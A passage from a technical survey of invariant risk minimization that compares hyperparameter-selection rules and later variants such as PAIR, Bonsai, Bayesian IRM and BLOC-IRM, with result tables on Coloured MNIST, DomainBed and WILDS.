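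Only the last column shows the original task. In the other two, the training data include the reversed environment. Colour then matches the label in about half of the pooled training images, so using it does little to reduce the training loss that ERM minimises.

In the last column, all nine methods scored between 10.0% and 10.5% under training-environment validation. With test-environment validation, IRMv1 reached 65.2% and the next best method 50.2%. Both rules selected from the same 20 training runs, so the search had produced much better models that training-environment validation did not select. Using test data also raised ERM's score by 20 points, to 30.0%, and this is the fair comparison for IRMv1's 65.2%.

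The 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported for IRMv1 is close to this oracle figure. The similarity doesn't prove that they tuned on the test environment, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that papers leave this possibility open when they omit their selection method.

Leave-one-environment-out validation fails for a different reason. With two training environments, each trial model is trained on only one. The ERM solution for a single environment already has a zero gradient, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero there and every $\lambda$ leads to the same minimum. The colour-only rule still scores highest, with 80% and 90% accuracy on the held-out environments.

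When colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 10% in the other, a model trained on the first learns to follow colour and scores about 10% on the second. A model trained on the second learns the opposite association and scores about 20% on the first. A network that has learned nothing scores 50% on both, so the selection rule probably chose settings under which the networks barely learned. This would explain the accuracies just below 50% in the table. With more training environments, each trial model could be trained on more than one, which would allow some comparison between them, but the method would still require an extra model for each environment.

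Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention two other ideas from the literature. One is to tune on a separate dataset that has several environments, which works only if the two datasets are similar enough. The other is to select by the method's own loss, including its penalty. This can compare runs that share the same $\lambda$, but it can't choose $\lambda$. Because the penalty is never negative, raising its weight can never lower the objective's minimum, so the smallest weight always looks best.

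### Scoring the penalty as well

PAIR-s, the selection rule that Chen and colleagues propose alongside their optimiser, avoids this problem by scoring every model with the same weights, whatever $\lambda$ it had in training. The score is

$$s = \hat{p}_0 L_{\text{ERM}} + \sum_i \hat{p}_i L_i$$

where $L_{\text{ERM}}$ is the training loss, the $L_i$ are the invariance penalties, and the weights $\hat{p}$ sum to 1. Their reasoning is that, without other information, a method's own penalty is the best available proxy for its OOD accuracy. (Their pseudocode selects the highest score, although one would expect a low value to be better for a weighted sum of losses.)

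The procedure first discards the early steps of each run and uses the score to pick one checkpoint from the rest. It then drops runs whose validation accuracy is below a threshold and uses the score again to choose among the remaining runs.

On Coloured MNIST, the digit-only rule has a lower weighted sum of loss and penalty than the ERM rule only if the penalty's weight is more than about 31 times the loss's weight. This figure assumes that the loss is averaged over environments and the penalty is summed. Chen and colleagues estimate the ratio of the losses from earlier runs and raise the penalty's relative weight by a factor of 100.

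The accuracy threshold matters too, because a network that always predicts zero has no penalty. The threshold lies a fixed fraction of the way from the lowest validation accuracy to the highest. If accuracies range from 50% for guessing to 85% for colour, any fraction above about 0.71 also excludes the digit-only rule. Setting the fraction therefore requires a guess about how much training accuracy an invariant model will lose.

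Chen and colleagues tested PAIR-s on Coloured MNIST with training-environment validation:

| Method and selection | Colour matches label in 90% of test images | In 80% | In 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRMv1, validation accuracy only | 72.3% | 72.6% | 9.9% |
| IRMv1, PAIR-s | 67.4% | 64.8% | 24.2% |
| Fishr, validation accuracy only | 72.2% | 73.1% | 9.9% |
| Fishr, PAIR-s | 69.1% | 70.9% | 22.6% |

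Selecting models with PAIR-s raised IRMv1's accuracy in the reversed-colour environment by 14.3 points to 24.2%, still far below the 50% that guessing would give. On average, then, the selected models still relied on colour, and this led them to wrong answers. IRMv1 also lost 4.9 and 7.8 points in the other two environments, so its average over all three rose only from 51.6% to 52.1%.

On TerraIncognita, a set of camera-trap photographs from four locations, selecting models with PAIR-s raised IRMv1's accuracy at the worst location from 35.6% to 37.0%. But accuracy fell at three of the four locations, and the average dropped from 44.9% to 41.1%. Someone who cares more about the worst case than the average might accept that tradeoff.

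Chen and colleagues say the score's main weakness is noise, because it relies on loss values from minibatches. Memorisation is another danger because it makes the penalty on the training data vanish, so computing the penalty on held-out examples would be safer.

### Calibration in each environment

Held-out data can also show whether a model's stated probabilities are right. A model is calibrated if, among the examples to which it gives a probability $p$ of having label 1, a share $p$ actually have it. Calibration across environments requires this in each environment separately:

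$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid f(X^e) = p] = p \quad \text{for every environment } e \text{ and every output } p$$

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) connects this condition to IRM. If a model is calibrated in two environments, the average label among examples where it outputs $p$ is $p$ in both. This is IRM's exact condition with the model's output as the representation. Conversely, the best unrestricted classifier on an invariant representation is calibrated in every environment.

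On Coloured MNIST, the digit-only rule passes this test, while the colour-only rule is overconfident in one training environment and underconfident in the other. Pooling the two environments would hide the error completely.

A calibration check also detects the spurious predictor that IRMv1's penalty misses in the two-bit example, because it tests each output value separately, so errors at different values cannot cancel. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* similarly uses calibration to examine the relaxations of IRM.

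Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gives every image a probability of 50% is calibrated whenever the labels are balanced. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* therefore recommends combining calibration with some guarantee of accuracy. A selection rule could discard every model whose calibration differs significantly between environments and keep the most accurate of the rest.

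Such a rule needs enough validation data to detect a difference between environments. With 100 held-out images per environment, a test at the usual 5% significance level would miss the difference between the colour-only rule's accuracies of 80% and 90% about half the time. With 1,000, it would almost never miss it. If the two environments were more alike, with accuracies of 84% and 86%, detecting the difference as reliably would take roughly 25 times as many images.

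Overfitting can also make a network overconfident in every environment, even if it uses only the digit. Applying the same confidence correction in every environment and then comparing their calibration would distinguish this from reliance on colour. More validation data from the training environments doesn't help when a spurious feature looks invariant in all of them. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' example, the sum of two spurious features passes IRM's test, and models that use this sum are also calibrated in the training environments.

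### Building the shift into the validation data

A practitioner who knows which feature is suspect can choose the weight better by building a validation set in which that feature doesn't predict the label. On Coloured MNIST, about 1,500 of every 10,000 validation images have a colour that contradicts the label, and these can be combined with 1,500 whose colour agrees with it. The colour-only rule then scores 50% and the digit-only rule 75%, so the weight can be chosen by ordinary validation accuracy.

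In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of resampling to text from two sources, such as clinical notes from two sites. In their training data, the label is positive about four times as often in one source as in the other. They build a series of test sets in which this imbalance gradually shrinks and then reverses, and measure each model's accuracy on the group of examples where it does worst.

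Across five runs with different random seeds, Tan and colleagues found no strong correlation between accuracy on data with the training imbalance and accuracy on data with the imbalance reversed. Five runs with the same settings are few, and may differ too little for a correlation to show. The size of the shift predicted accuracy much better, explaining between 86% and 97% of its variation on the three datasets. They therefore recommend testing a model on a range of artificial shifts before using it.

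Even with access to the reversed data, they found no point in ERM's training at which its accuracy on that data came close to its accuracy on data like the training set. A selection rule only helps if at least one of the candidate models is good.

### The assumption inside a selection rule

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a strategy for choosing its hyperparameters, and that whoever proposes the method should specify one. One reply is that no strategy can work without some knowledge of the expected shift. Suppose colour might match the label in either 10% or 95% of future images. A rule that uses only colour would score 10% in the first case and 95% in the second, while a rule that uses only the digit would score 75% in both. The training data are the same either way, so any strategy based on them alone makes the same choice in both cases and picks the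 worse rule in one of them.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz largely agree with this. They write that model selection requires assumptions about how test data relate to training data, and that nobody can test these assumptions in advance. They also accept that an incomplete method can be a useful step in research, as long as its oracle-selection results are clearly labelled. The two views are therefore compatible, since model selection needs some knowledge of how the test and training data are related, and a selection rule makes that knowledge explicit.

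IRM assumes that a link that varied between training environments may change further in the test environment. Training-environment validation assumes that the test data will resemble the training mixture, and if that were true, ERM would be the better method. Using this rule to tune IRMv1 therefore contradicts the reason for using IRMv1. PAIR-s and calibration are consistent with IRM's assumption, but each still needs a tolerance that cannot be determined from the training data.

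Sometimes the practical answer is to collect a little data from the new environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of them. In the reversed environment of Coloured MNIST, 20 labelled images would almost certainly be enough to tell the digit-only rule from the colour-only rule, since the first would get about 15 right and the second about two.

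## Methods meant to ease the tuning

Several later methods are meant to make the result depend less on the penalty weight and the warm-up. Some address the fixed weight, and others address the features a network has when the penalty is applied, overfitting, or the form of the penalty.

### Letting the optimiser set the weights

PAIR, the optimiser that Chen and colleagues developed for IRMX (IRMv1 plus V-REx), recalculates the weights of the training loss and the penalties at every step. The user supplies a preference vector $p$, with one positive number per objective, and PAIR looks for a model on the Pareto front where

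$$p_0 L_{\text{ERM}} = p_1 L_{\text{IRMv1}} = p_2 L_{\text{V-REx}}$$

Training has two phases. The descent phase minimises only the training loss, like an ordinary warm-up. In the balance phase, each step works as follows:

1. Compute the three losses and their gradients.
2. Multiply each loss by its preference and measure how unequal the products are.
3. Solve a small linear program for three nonnegative weights that sum to 1. It looks for the combined gradient that best evens out the products, and the step must not raise the objective with the largest product.
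4. Update the model with the weighted gradient.

Chen and colleagues mostly use the preference vector $(1, 10^{10}, 10^{12})$. In the two-feature model of Coloured MNIST, the ERM solution has a training loss of 0.35, a total IRMv1 penalty of 0.0066 and a risk variance (the V-REx penalty) of 0.0047. Multiplying these values by their preference weights gives 0.35, 66 million and 4.7 billion, so the first steps of the balance phase have to avoid raising the V-REx penalty.

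Their results on the original task and on a modified version with 10% label noise, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Method | Original | 10% label noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 17.1% | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| V-REx | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| IRMX with a fixed weight | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| IRMX with PAIR | 69.2% | 83.7% |

PAIR clearly improves on IRMX when IRMX uses the same fixed weight for both penalties. Chen and colleagues also gave each penalty its own weight and tried 294 combinations of the two weights and the warm-up length, but IRMX still did no better than PAIR.

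PAIR's advantage over plain V-REx is much less certain. It is 0.6 points on the original task and 0.8 on the modified one, and the standard deviations across runs are 0.7 and about 1.2 points respectively. The 69.2% comes from the best of three versions of PAIR, which differ in the part of the network whose gradients they use. The other two scored 68.6%, the same as V-REx. When Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on different hardware, PAIR led by 0.3 points on both tasks. They chose every method's settings using validation data from the test distribution, so these figures don't measure how well the methods work without such data.

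PAIR helps more when there are many penalties to balance. With the information bottleneck, V-REx and Fishr all added to IRMv1, a fixed-weight sum scored 50.0% on the original task, while PAIR scored 66.9%. But PAIR can't make up for a poor choice of penalties. With only the information bottleneck added to IRMv1, it scored 61.1%, less than IRMv1 by itself.

### Is the preference vector λ in another form?

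Choosing a preference vector is largely equivalent to choosing a penalty weight. A penalty weight fixes the slope of the Pareto front at the chosen model, while a preference vector fixes the ratio of the losses there. Where the front is convex, each ratio corresponds to one slope. In the three-variable regression, with only the training loss and the IRMv1 penalty, a preference of $10^{10}$ leads to the same rule as a $\lambda$ of about 66 million.

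The two differ where the front is not convex. In the earlier example with three models, no value of $\lambda$ selects model B, whose loss and penalty are both 6, but equal preferences select it.

The results are also less sensitive to the ratio. In the regression, a preference of $10^{10}$ leaves a weight of 0.007 on $X_2$, and one of $10^8$ leaves 0.021, so a hundredfold change in the setting only triples the error. On Coloured MNIST, the usual vector sets a target for the IRMv1 penalty ten billion times smaller than the training loss, or about $6 \times 10^{-11}$ for the digit-only rule. With 25,000 images per environment, sampling error alone gives that rule an average penalty about 300,000 times larger than the target. Such a vector in effect requires the penalties to be as small as possible, which may be why quite different vectors give similar results. Chen and colleagues advise only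 that the preference for the penalties should be large enough, and higher for those that are easier to optimise.

The method still requires some tuning. On six real datasets, they kept the preference for V-REx at $10^{12}$ but used $10^8$, $10^{10}$ or $10^{12}$ for IRMv1, depending on the dataset. The length of the descent phase and the learning rate must also be chosen. The learning rate had to be larger than usual because they switched to a different optimiser for the balance phase. The unbiased minibatch estimate of the IRMv1 penalty can be negative, and the linear program cannot use negative values, so they flip the sign of negative estimates and multiply them by another tuned number between 0.0001 and 1.

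Even the baselines have settings that are easy to overlook. Chen and colleagues trained IRMv1 with Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients. Clearing these averages when the penalty switches on improved IRMv1 on Coloured MNIST, but was not necessary for V-REx.

### Starting from richer features

Another approach keeps the penalty but changes the network it is applied to. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) began *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* by measuring how much nine methods depend on the warm-up. From random initialisation, all nine failed on Coloured MNIST at each of the five penalty weights tested. Training with ERM first helped, but the best number of epochs varied between methods, and too many could lower accuracy by more than 20%.

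They conclude that the penalties are too strong to optimise reliably and too weak to enforce invariance. To test whether the penalties enforce invariance, they started six methods from a network that used only the digit, and test accuracy drifted from its starting value. Chen and colleagues ran a later version of this test with plain gradient descent, because Adam takes larger steps when gradients stay small, and V-REx kept its invariance. Part of the drift may therefore come from the optimiser.

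Their remedy, Bonsai, collects a range of useful features before any penalty applies. It starts with discovery rounds, the first of which is ordinary ERM on the pooled data, stopped before it overfits. Bonsai then splits the training examples into those the network classified correctly and those it got wrong, and trains a new network to minimise the larger of the two groups' losses. Later rounds add more groups in the same way.

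Coloured MNIST shows why this works. The first network predicts the label from colour and is right on 85% of the images. Colour always matches the label in the group it got right and never does in the group it got wrong. A network that has to do well on both groups gains nothing from colour, so in the second round it learns to use the digit.

A synthesis step then combines the discoveries. A single network with one linear output layer per round learns to reproduce the predictions of all the earlier networks, so its representation has to contain both colour and digit. The invariance penalty is applied afterwards, either to the whole network or only to a new classifier on top of the frozen representation. The test accuracies on Coloured MNIST, with two discovery rounds, were:

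| Method | Random start | ERM first | Bonsai | Bonsai, frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRMv1 | 54.0% | 68.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| V-REx | 53.1% | 69.3% | 70.3% | 69.9% |
| IGA | 51.8% | 50.7% | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| Fishr | 53.9% | 69.2% | 70.2% | 69.4% |
| ERM | 27.3% | 27.3% | 43.4% | 35.6% |

A network trained without colour reached 72.1%. Compared with a well-chosen warm-up, the frozen features improved IRMv1 by one point and IGA by 19. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou chose the settings using test accuracy. They say this favours the "ERM first" column, because its results depend most on the number of warm-up epochs, a setting that Bonsai does not need. For IRMv1, the main benefit of the frozen features on this task is therefore having one fewer setting to tune.

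Bonsai makes no assumption about which discovered feature is invariant. Some other methods assume that the invariant feature is the second easiest to learn. To test this, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou changed the noise so that the digit predicted the label better than colour did. On the changed task, a method that relies on the assumption scored 51.0%, down from 70.9% on the original task, while V-REx on frozen Bonsai features scored 84.0%.

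They also tried Bonsai on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals in which the task is to detect tumours. Three hospitals supplied the training data and another the test data. With settings chosen on held-out images from the training hospitals, the average accuracy and standard deviation over five runs were:

| Starting point | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 66.6% ± 9.8 | 68.6% ± 6.8 | 69.1% ± 8.1 |
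| Bonsai, two rounds, frozen | 78.2% ± 2.6 | 78.0% ± 2.1 | 77.9% ± 2.7 |
| Bonsai, three rounds, frozen | 72.9% ± 5.3 | 72.7% ± 5.5 | 72.7% ± 5.4 |

Two rounds of discovery raised accuracy by about ten points and made the runs much more consistent. Accuracy also varied more smoothly with the penalty weight, where it had been erratic after ordinary ERM training. But ERM did as well as IRMv1 on the same frozen features, so the penalties added nothing. On Coloured MNIST the penalty was still needed, because ERM uses colour even when the digit is readily available. Whether rich features can replace the penalty seems to depend on whether the training loss and invariance conflict in the data.

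The number of rounds is a new setting, and the table shows that it matters. The third round's network scored only 61.8% by itself, compared with 73.2% for the second round's, and its weaker features had to share the same fixed-size representation.

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training needs this help. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski argued in 2022 that ERM may already learn enough features for OOD accuracy, in which case only the final classifier needs changing. On Camelyon17, however, IRMv1 scored 69.6% on frozen ERM features and 78.0% with Bonsai, so the ERM features lacked something useful on that dataset. Chen and colleagues nevertheless froze the ERM features on two large datasets to save memory.

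### Penalties for networks that overfit

The penalty vanishes when a network memorises its labels. To address this, Lin proposed Bayesian IRM, which replaces the single best classifier in each environment with a posterior distribution that gives each possible classifier a probability given the data. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* states that this distribution should be the same in every environment if the features are invariant.

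A distribution over a feature's reliability shows how strong the evidence is that the reliability differs between environments. Suppose colour matches the label in 16 of 20 images in one environment and 18 of 20 in the other. Starting from a uniform prior, the estimated reliability of colour is 77% ± 9 in the first and 86% ± 7 in the second. These ranges overlap, so there is little evidence of a difference. With 10,000 images per environment and the same proportions, the ranges shrink to less than half a percentage point either side and no longer overlap. A single estimate for each environment would show about the same gap in both cases. The method still needs a penalty weight, as well as a prior.

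Sparse IRM, from Zhou and co-workers (2022), restricts the features instead. According to *RELand* (2023), a system for estimating landmine risk, Sparse IRM learns a random mask that filters out spurious features. RELand starts from a compact network rather than pruning a large one, and applies a single mask to its input features. Both designs leave less capacity for memorisation, but they still need a well-chosen penalty because a simple shortcut such as colour takes up very little capacity. The strength of the mask is another setting to tune.

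In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) independently tested Bayesian IRM and sparse IRM alongside the older methods. They varied the width of the network on Coloured MNIST. Nearly every method lost accuracy above the usual 390 units per layer. From about 800 units, Bayesian IRM, sparse IRM and the team's own method held up best. This supports the claim that Bayesian IRM and sparse IRM resist overfitting in larger networks.

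At the usual width, there is much less to gain. The comparison used the average accuracy over 19 test environments, in which colour disagrees with the label in 5% to 95% of images:

| Method | Full batch (50,000 images) | Batches of 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IRMv1 | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| V-REx | 67.4% | 68.4% |
| Fishr | 67.5% | 68.7% |
| IRM games | 65.7% | 67.7% |
| Bayesian IRM | 67.9% | 68.7% |
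| Sparse IRM | 67.7% | 68.8% |

Reducing the batch size improved IRMv1 more than switching to any other method did. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues attribute this to noise in small batches, which helps the optimiser leave poor local minima. They also tried three techniques developed for training with large batches. The best of them raised the average over seven methods from 67.0% to 67.6%, while small batches raised it to 68.4%.

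This result is a little surprising, since noisy estimates of the penalty can favour the null solution when the weight is large. But a network already far from the null solution may never return to it. A batch of 1,024 is also not very small, so the finding does not imply that a batch of 32 would be even better.

The choice of test environment can also change which method looks best. When colour was wrong in 90% of test images, IRM games beat Fishr and Fishr beat IRMv1, but the order reversed when colour was wrong in less than 40%. A one-point lead on the standard test is therefore weak evidence that a variant learned a more invariant predictor.

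Comparisons between papers are even weaker. With ordinary ERM pretraining, IRMv1 scored 66.9% in Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment, 67.3% in Chen and colleagues' and 68.9% in Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou's. This two-point spread is as large as most of the improvements reported for the remedies on this task.

### A closer approximation to the two-level problem

IRMv1 fixes the classifier at 1 to avoid training one for each environment. BLOC-IRM, the method that Zhang, Sharma and colleagues propose, brings the inner training back in a cheap form. For a given representation with parameters $\theta$, each environment $e$ takes one gradient step on its own classifier $w^e$. The method then averages the classifiers into $w^*$ and updates the representation to reduce

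$$\sum_e \left[ R^e(w^* \circ \Phi_\theta) + \gamma \left\| \nabla_w R^e(w^* \circ \Phi_\theta) \right\|^2 \right]$$

The update takes into account that $w^*$ itself changes with $\theta$, by differentiating through the inner gradient step.

BLOC-IRM takes from IRM games the idea of averaging the environments' classifiers. It keeps a penalty because the average may not be optimal in any environment. For example, in the three-variable regression, the average of the two best multipliers for the pooled ERM rule is slightly too high for one environment and too low for the other, so the gradients are not zero.

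Zhang, Sharma and colleagues tested the method on two artificial image tasks and on CelebA, a set of face photographs. The shortcut is the background colour of an object in the first task and an MNIST digit attached to a CIFAR photograph in the second. In CelebA, hair colour predicts whether the person is smiling.

| Method | Coloured objects | CIFAR with MNIST | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
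| ERM | 41.1% | 40.4% | 72.4% |
| IRMv1 | 64.4% | 61.5% | 72.5% |
| Bayesian IRM | 65.1% | 63.0% | 72.9% |
| Sparse IRM | 65.0% | 62.2% | 72.4% |
| BLOC-IRM | 66.0% | 63.7% | 73.4% |

BLOC-IRM has the highest average in each column, but on the artificial tasks IRMv1 already achieves almost all of the improvement over ERM. On CelebA, all the methods are within one point of each other. BLOC-IRM approximates the exact objective better, but its weight $\gamma$ plays the same role as $\lambda$ and so is no easier to choose. The method also adds two settings, the size and number of the inner gradient steps. The figures for BLOC-IRM, PAIR and Bonsai each come from the team that designed the method.

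### Extrapolating the penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, start from the weakness that Lin identified. They prove that if the total training risk is at most $\delta$, the IRMv1 penalty, which is a squared derivative, is at most $2L\delta$ in each environment, where $L$ bounds how fast the derivative can change. When the environments are similar, a model can more easily reach a low training risk, and therefore a small penalty, by using spurious features.

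They want to apply the extrapolation idea behind V-REx to the penalty. This requires a penalty that averages in a simple way when two environments are mixed. The IRMv1 penalty does not, because it averages the derivative over examples first and squares it afterwards. Yoshida and Slavakis reverse the order and square the derivative for each example:

$$J^e(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\nabla_{w|w=1}\,\ell(w \cdot \Phi(X^e), Y^e)\right)^2\right]$$

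This quantity is never smaller than the IRMv1 penalty. One version of the method penalises the worst extrapolated mixture, with weights that may be negative down to a limit $\alpha_{\min}$. The other adds the variance across environments to the sum:

$$\gamma\,\text{Var}(J^1, \dots, J^m) + \sum_e J^e$$

Yoshida and Slavakis report better accuracy and calibration than earlier IRM variants on synthetic data and four image datasets.

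Squaring first has a cost that a calculation on Coloured MNIST makes visible. With exact expectations, the new quantity has these values:

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digit only | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Colour only | 0.489 | 0.278 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 |

The digit-only rule has equal values in both environments, so the variance term correctly ranks it above the colour-only rule. Its values would be zero under IRMv1, but here they are not, because a quarter of the labels are noise and each noisy label produces a large derivative. If $\lambda$ multiplies the whole penalty, the null solution has a lower objective than the digit-only rule once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.6. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the digit-only rule has a lower objective than the colour-only rule only if $\gamma$ is above about 220. The user therefore has to balance two settings,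 whereas IRMv1 has only one.

Like V-REx, the method has difficulty with label noise that varies between environments. In the three-variable regression, the correct rule has values of 400 and 1,600, and the pooled ERM rule has values of about 73 and 148. Both the sum and the variance are lower for the pooled ERM rule, which is the wrong one. Squaring each example's derivative gives the biased minibatch estimate of the IRMv1 penalty with a batch size of one. Comparing the values across environments makes up for that bias only if the noise is similar in each.

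### A limit or a probability in place of a weight

Lagrangian forms let the user choose a limit on the penalty instead of its weight, $\lambda$. During training, $\lambda$ rises while the penalty is above the limit and falls while it is below. In the three-variable regression, a limit of 0.0024 on the total penalty would bring $\lambda$ to about 1,000, which leaves a weight of 0.235 on $X_2$. The limit is easier to interpret than $\lambda$ because it applies directly to the penalty, but the user still has to know that 0.0024 is too lenient here.

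Adjusting $\lambda$ this way also may not reach the non-convex parts of the front. In the example with models A, B and C, a limit of 6 on the penalty should lead to B. But the weighted sum is lowest at A for any $\lambda$ below 1 and at C for any $\lambda$ above 1. If training found the exact minimum each time, $\lambda$ would keep rising above 1 because A exceeds the limit and falling back below 1 because C is well within it, and training would never select B.

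In their plain form, total-variation penalties add up the absolute size of a gradient instead of its square. A finite penalty weight can then remove a spurious feature completely, as with the absolute-value version of the IRMv1 penalty, but optimisation is harder and the user still has to choose the weight.

Quantile risk minimisation replaces the penalty weight $\lambda$ with a probability $\alpha$. It treats the training environments as a random sample and minimises the $\alpha$-quantile of the risk, which is the level that the risk in a new environment would stay below with probability $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ this is the median risk, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes the worst-case risk. Unlike $\lambda$, $\alpha$ has the same meaning on every dataset, so a user can choose it according to how serious a failure would be.

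The difficulty moves to estimating the quantile. On Coloured MNIST, the ERM rule of the two-feature model has risks of 0.42 and 0.29 in the training environments, and the digit-only rule has a risk of 0.56 in both. If we assume that each rule's risks follow a normal distribution and estimate the spread from its two values, the digit-only rule has the lower quantile only for $\alpha$ above about 98%. Two environments give almost no information about the 98th percentile, so the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution. With dozens of environments, the estimate would rest more on data, but it would apply only to future environments drawn from the same distribution as the training ones, which excludes a complete reversal of the colours.

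## Results on benchmarks and applied data

Most demonstrations of IRM use data to which a researcher deliberately added a shortcut. DomainBed mostly uses photographs and drawings that other people collected without a particular shortcut in mind. In the version published in 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared fourteen methods on seven datasets, using each environment in turn as the test environment. They trained 58,000 models, using 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and test environment, with three repeats. Trying more than 20 settings did not improve the results much.

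Outside the two MNIST tasks, every method started from the same network, a ResNet-50 already trained on the ImageNet photographs. With training-environment validation, the OOD accuracies in per cent were:

| Dataset | What differs between environments | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured MNIST | How often colour matches the label | 51.5 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digit | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
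| VLCS | Photo collection | 77.5 | 78.5 | 78.3 |
| PACS | Art, cartoon, photo or sketch | 85.5 | 83.5 | 84.9 |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product picture or photo | 66.5 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| TerraIncognita | Camera-trap location | 46.1 | 47.6 | 46.4 |
| DomainNet | Six styles, from photos to quick drawings | 40.9 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| Average | | 66.6 | 65.4 | 65.6 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of the features across environments, had the highest average, 67.5%. On four of the datasets, ERM averaged 81.9%, slightly above the 81.6% average of the best published results, even though Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz picked the strongest competitor separately for each dataset.

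### One dataset behind most of the gap

DomainNet accounts for 1.0 of the 1.2 points by which IRMv1 trails ERM. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reproduces the DomainBed results without DomainNet, where ERM leads IRMv1 by only 70.9% to 70.6%. V-REx would be about level with ERM on the same six datasets.

Both penalties also gave erratic results on DomainNet, with standard errors close to three points, compared with 0.1 for ERM. IRMv1's accuracy there was 33.9% with ordinary validation, but only 28.0% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected models on the test environment. Their test-selection rule considers only the final state of each run, whereas ordinary validation can pick an earlier one. Since selecting on test data should otherwise help, IRMv1's accuracy probably fell late in training, perhaps after the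 penalty took effect, although the large standard errors leave some doubt.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that most of the methods can behave like ERM if their penalty weight is close to zero. The search range for IRMv1's $\lambda$ started at 0.1, which may be too strong for DomainNet. If so, the seven-point deficit is due more to the search range than to invariance.

Tuning doesn't fully explain IRMv1's results. Selecting on the test environment put IRMv1 about ten points ahead of ERM on Coloured MNIST. On the five datasets other than Coloured MNIST and DomainNet, IRMv1 averaged 74.5% and ERM 76.3% under the same rule, so the search had found no IRMv1 models good enough to overtake ERM there.

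### How stable the ranking is

These averages can change enough between runs of the benchmark to reverse the order of IRMv1 and ERM. In July 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported 69.2% for IRMv1 and 68.9% for ERM with model selection on the test environment. In the published version, IRMv1 scored 66.9% and ERM 68.7%. With training-environment validation, ERM was ahead in both versions, by 1.0 and 1.2 points.

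Chen and colleagues later reran part of the protocol. On TerraIncognita, ERM averaged 46.4% and IRMv1 44.9%, whereas IRMv1 had led by 1.5 points in the published DomainBed results. On PACS, with access to test-environment validation data, ERM averaged 84.8% and IRMv1 84.5%. Differences of a point or two on a single dataset are therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

The choice of network affects OOD accuracy more than the choice between ERM and IRMv1. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's OOD accuracy by 3.7 points, three times the gap between the two methods. Data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) added another half point. They suspect that OOD accuracy on these datasets mainly reflects the pretrained network's accuracy on ImageNet. They compared the networks only under ERM, so their results don't show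 whether an invariance penalty becomes more or less useful as networks improve.

According to *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, DomainBed also standardised the network, the data splits and the augmentation, which makes comparisons fairer. But this ties the result to those choices. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that nobody can prove in general that a method does not beat ERM, only that it did not do so in a particular setting.

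### Natural shifts in WILDS

WILDS, which Koh and co-workers introduced in 2021, is a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice. Chen and colleagues used six of them to compare nine methods, including PAIR, their optimiser for the combined IRMv1 and V-REx penalties (IRMX):

| Dataset and task | Measure | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | IRMX | PAIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
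| Camelyon17: tumours, new hospital | Accuracy (%) | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 64.2 ± 8.1 | 71.5 ± 8.3 | 67.0 ± 6.6 | 74.0 ± 7.0 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | Worst-group accuracy (%) | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 66.3 ± 2.1 | 64.9 ± 1.2 | 74.3 ± 0.8 | 75.2 ± 0.7 |
| FMoW: land use from satellite images | Worst-region accuracy (%) | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 30.0 ± 1.4 | 27.2 ± 0.8 | 33.7 ± 0.8 | 35.5 ± 1.1 |
| iWildCam: animals, new camera traps | Macro F1 (%) | 30.8 ± 1.3 | 15.1 ± 4.9 | 27.6 ± 0.7 | 26.6 ± 0.9 | 27.9 ± 0.7 |
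| PovertyMap: wealth from satellite images | Worst-group correlation | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.07 | 0.40 ± 0.06 | 0.45 ± 0.04 | 0.47 ± 0.06 |
| RxRx1: genetic treatment of cells | Accuracy (%) | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 8.2 ± 0.8 | 7.5 ± 0.8 | 28.7 ± 0.2 | 28.8 ± 0.1 |

(Macro F1 gives rare and common species equal weight. The ± figures show the spread across runs.)

IRMv1 beat ERM on only one dataset, CivilComments, and had the worst average rank of the nine methods. Its ten-point lead on CivilComments is weaker evidence for invariance than it looks, because all eight alternatives beat ERM there. CivilComments is scored by accuracy on the worst group, so any method that gives more weight to small or difficult groups has an advantage over ERM. GroupDRO, which only gives more weight to groups with a high loss, scored 70.0%.

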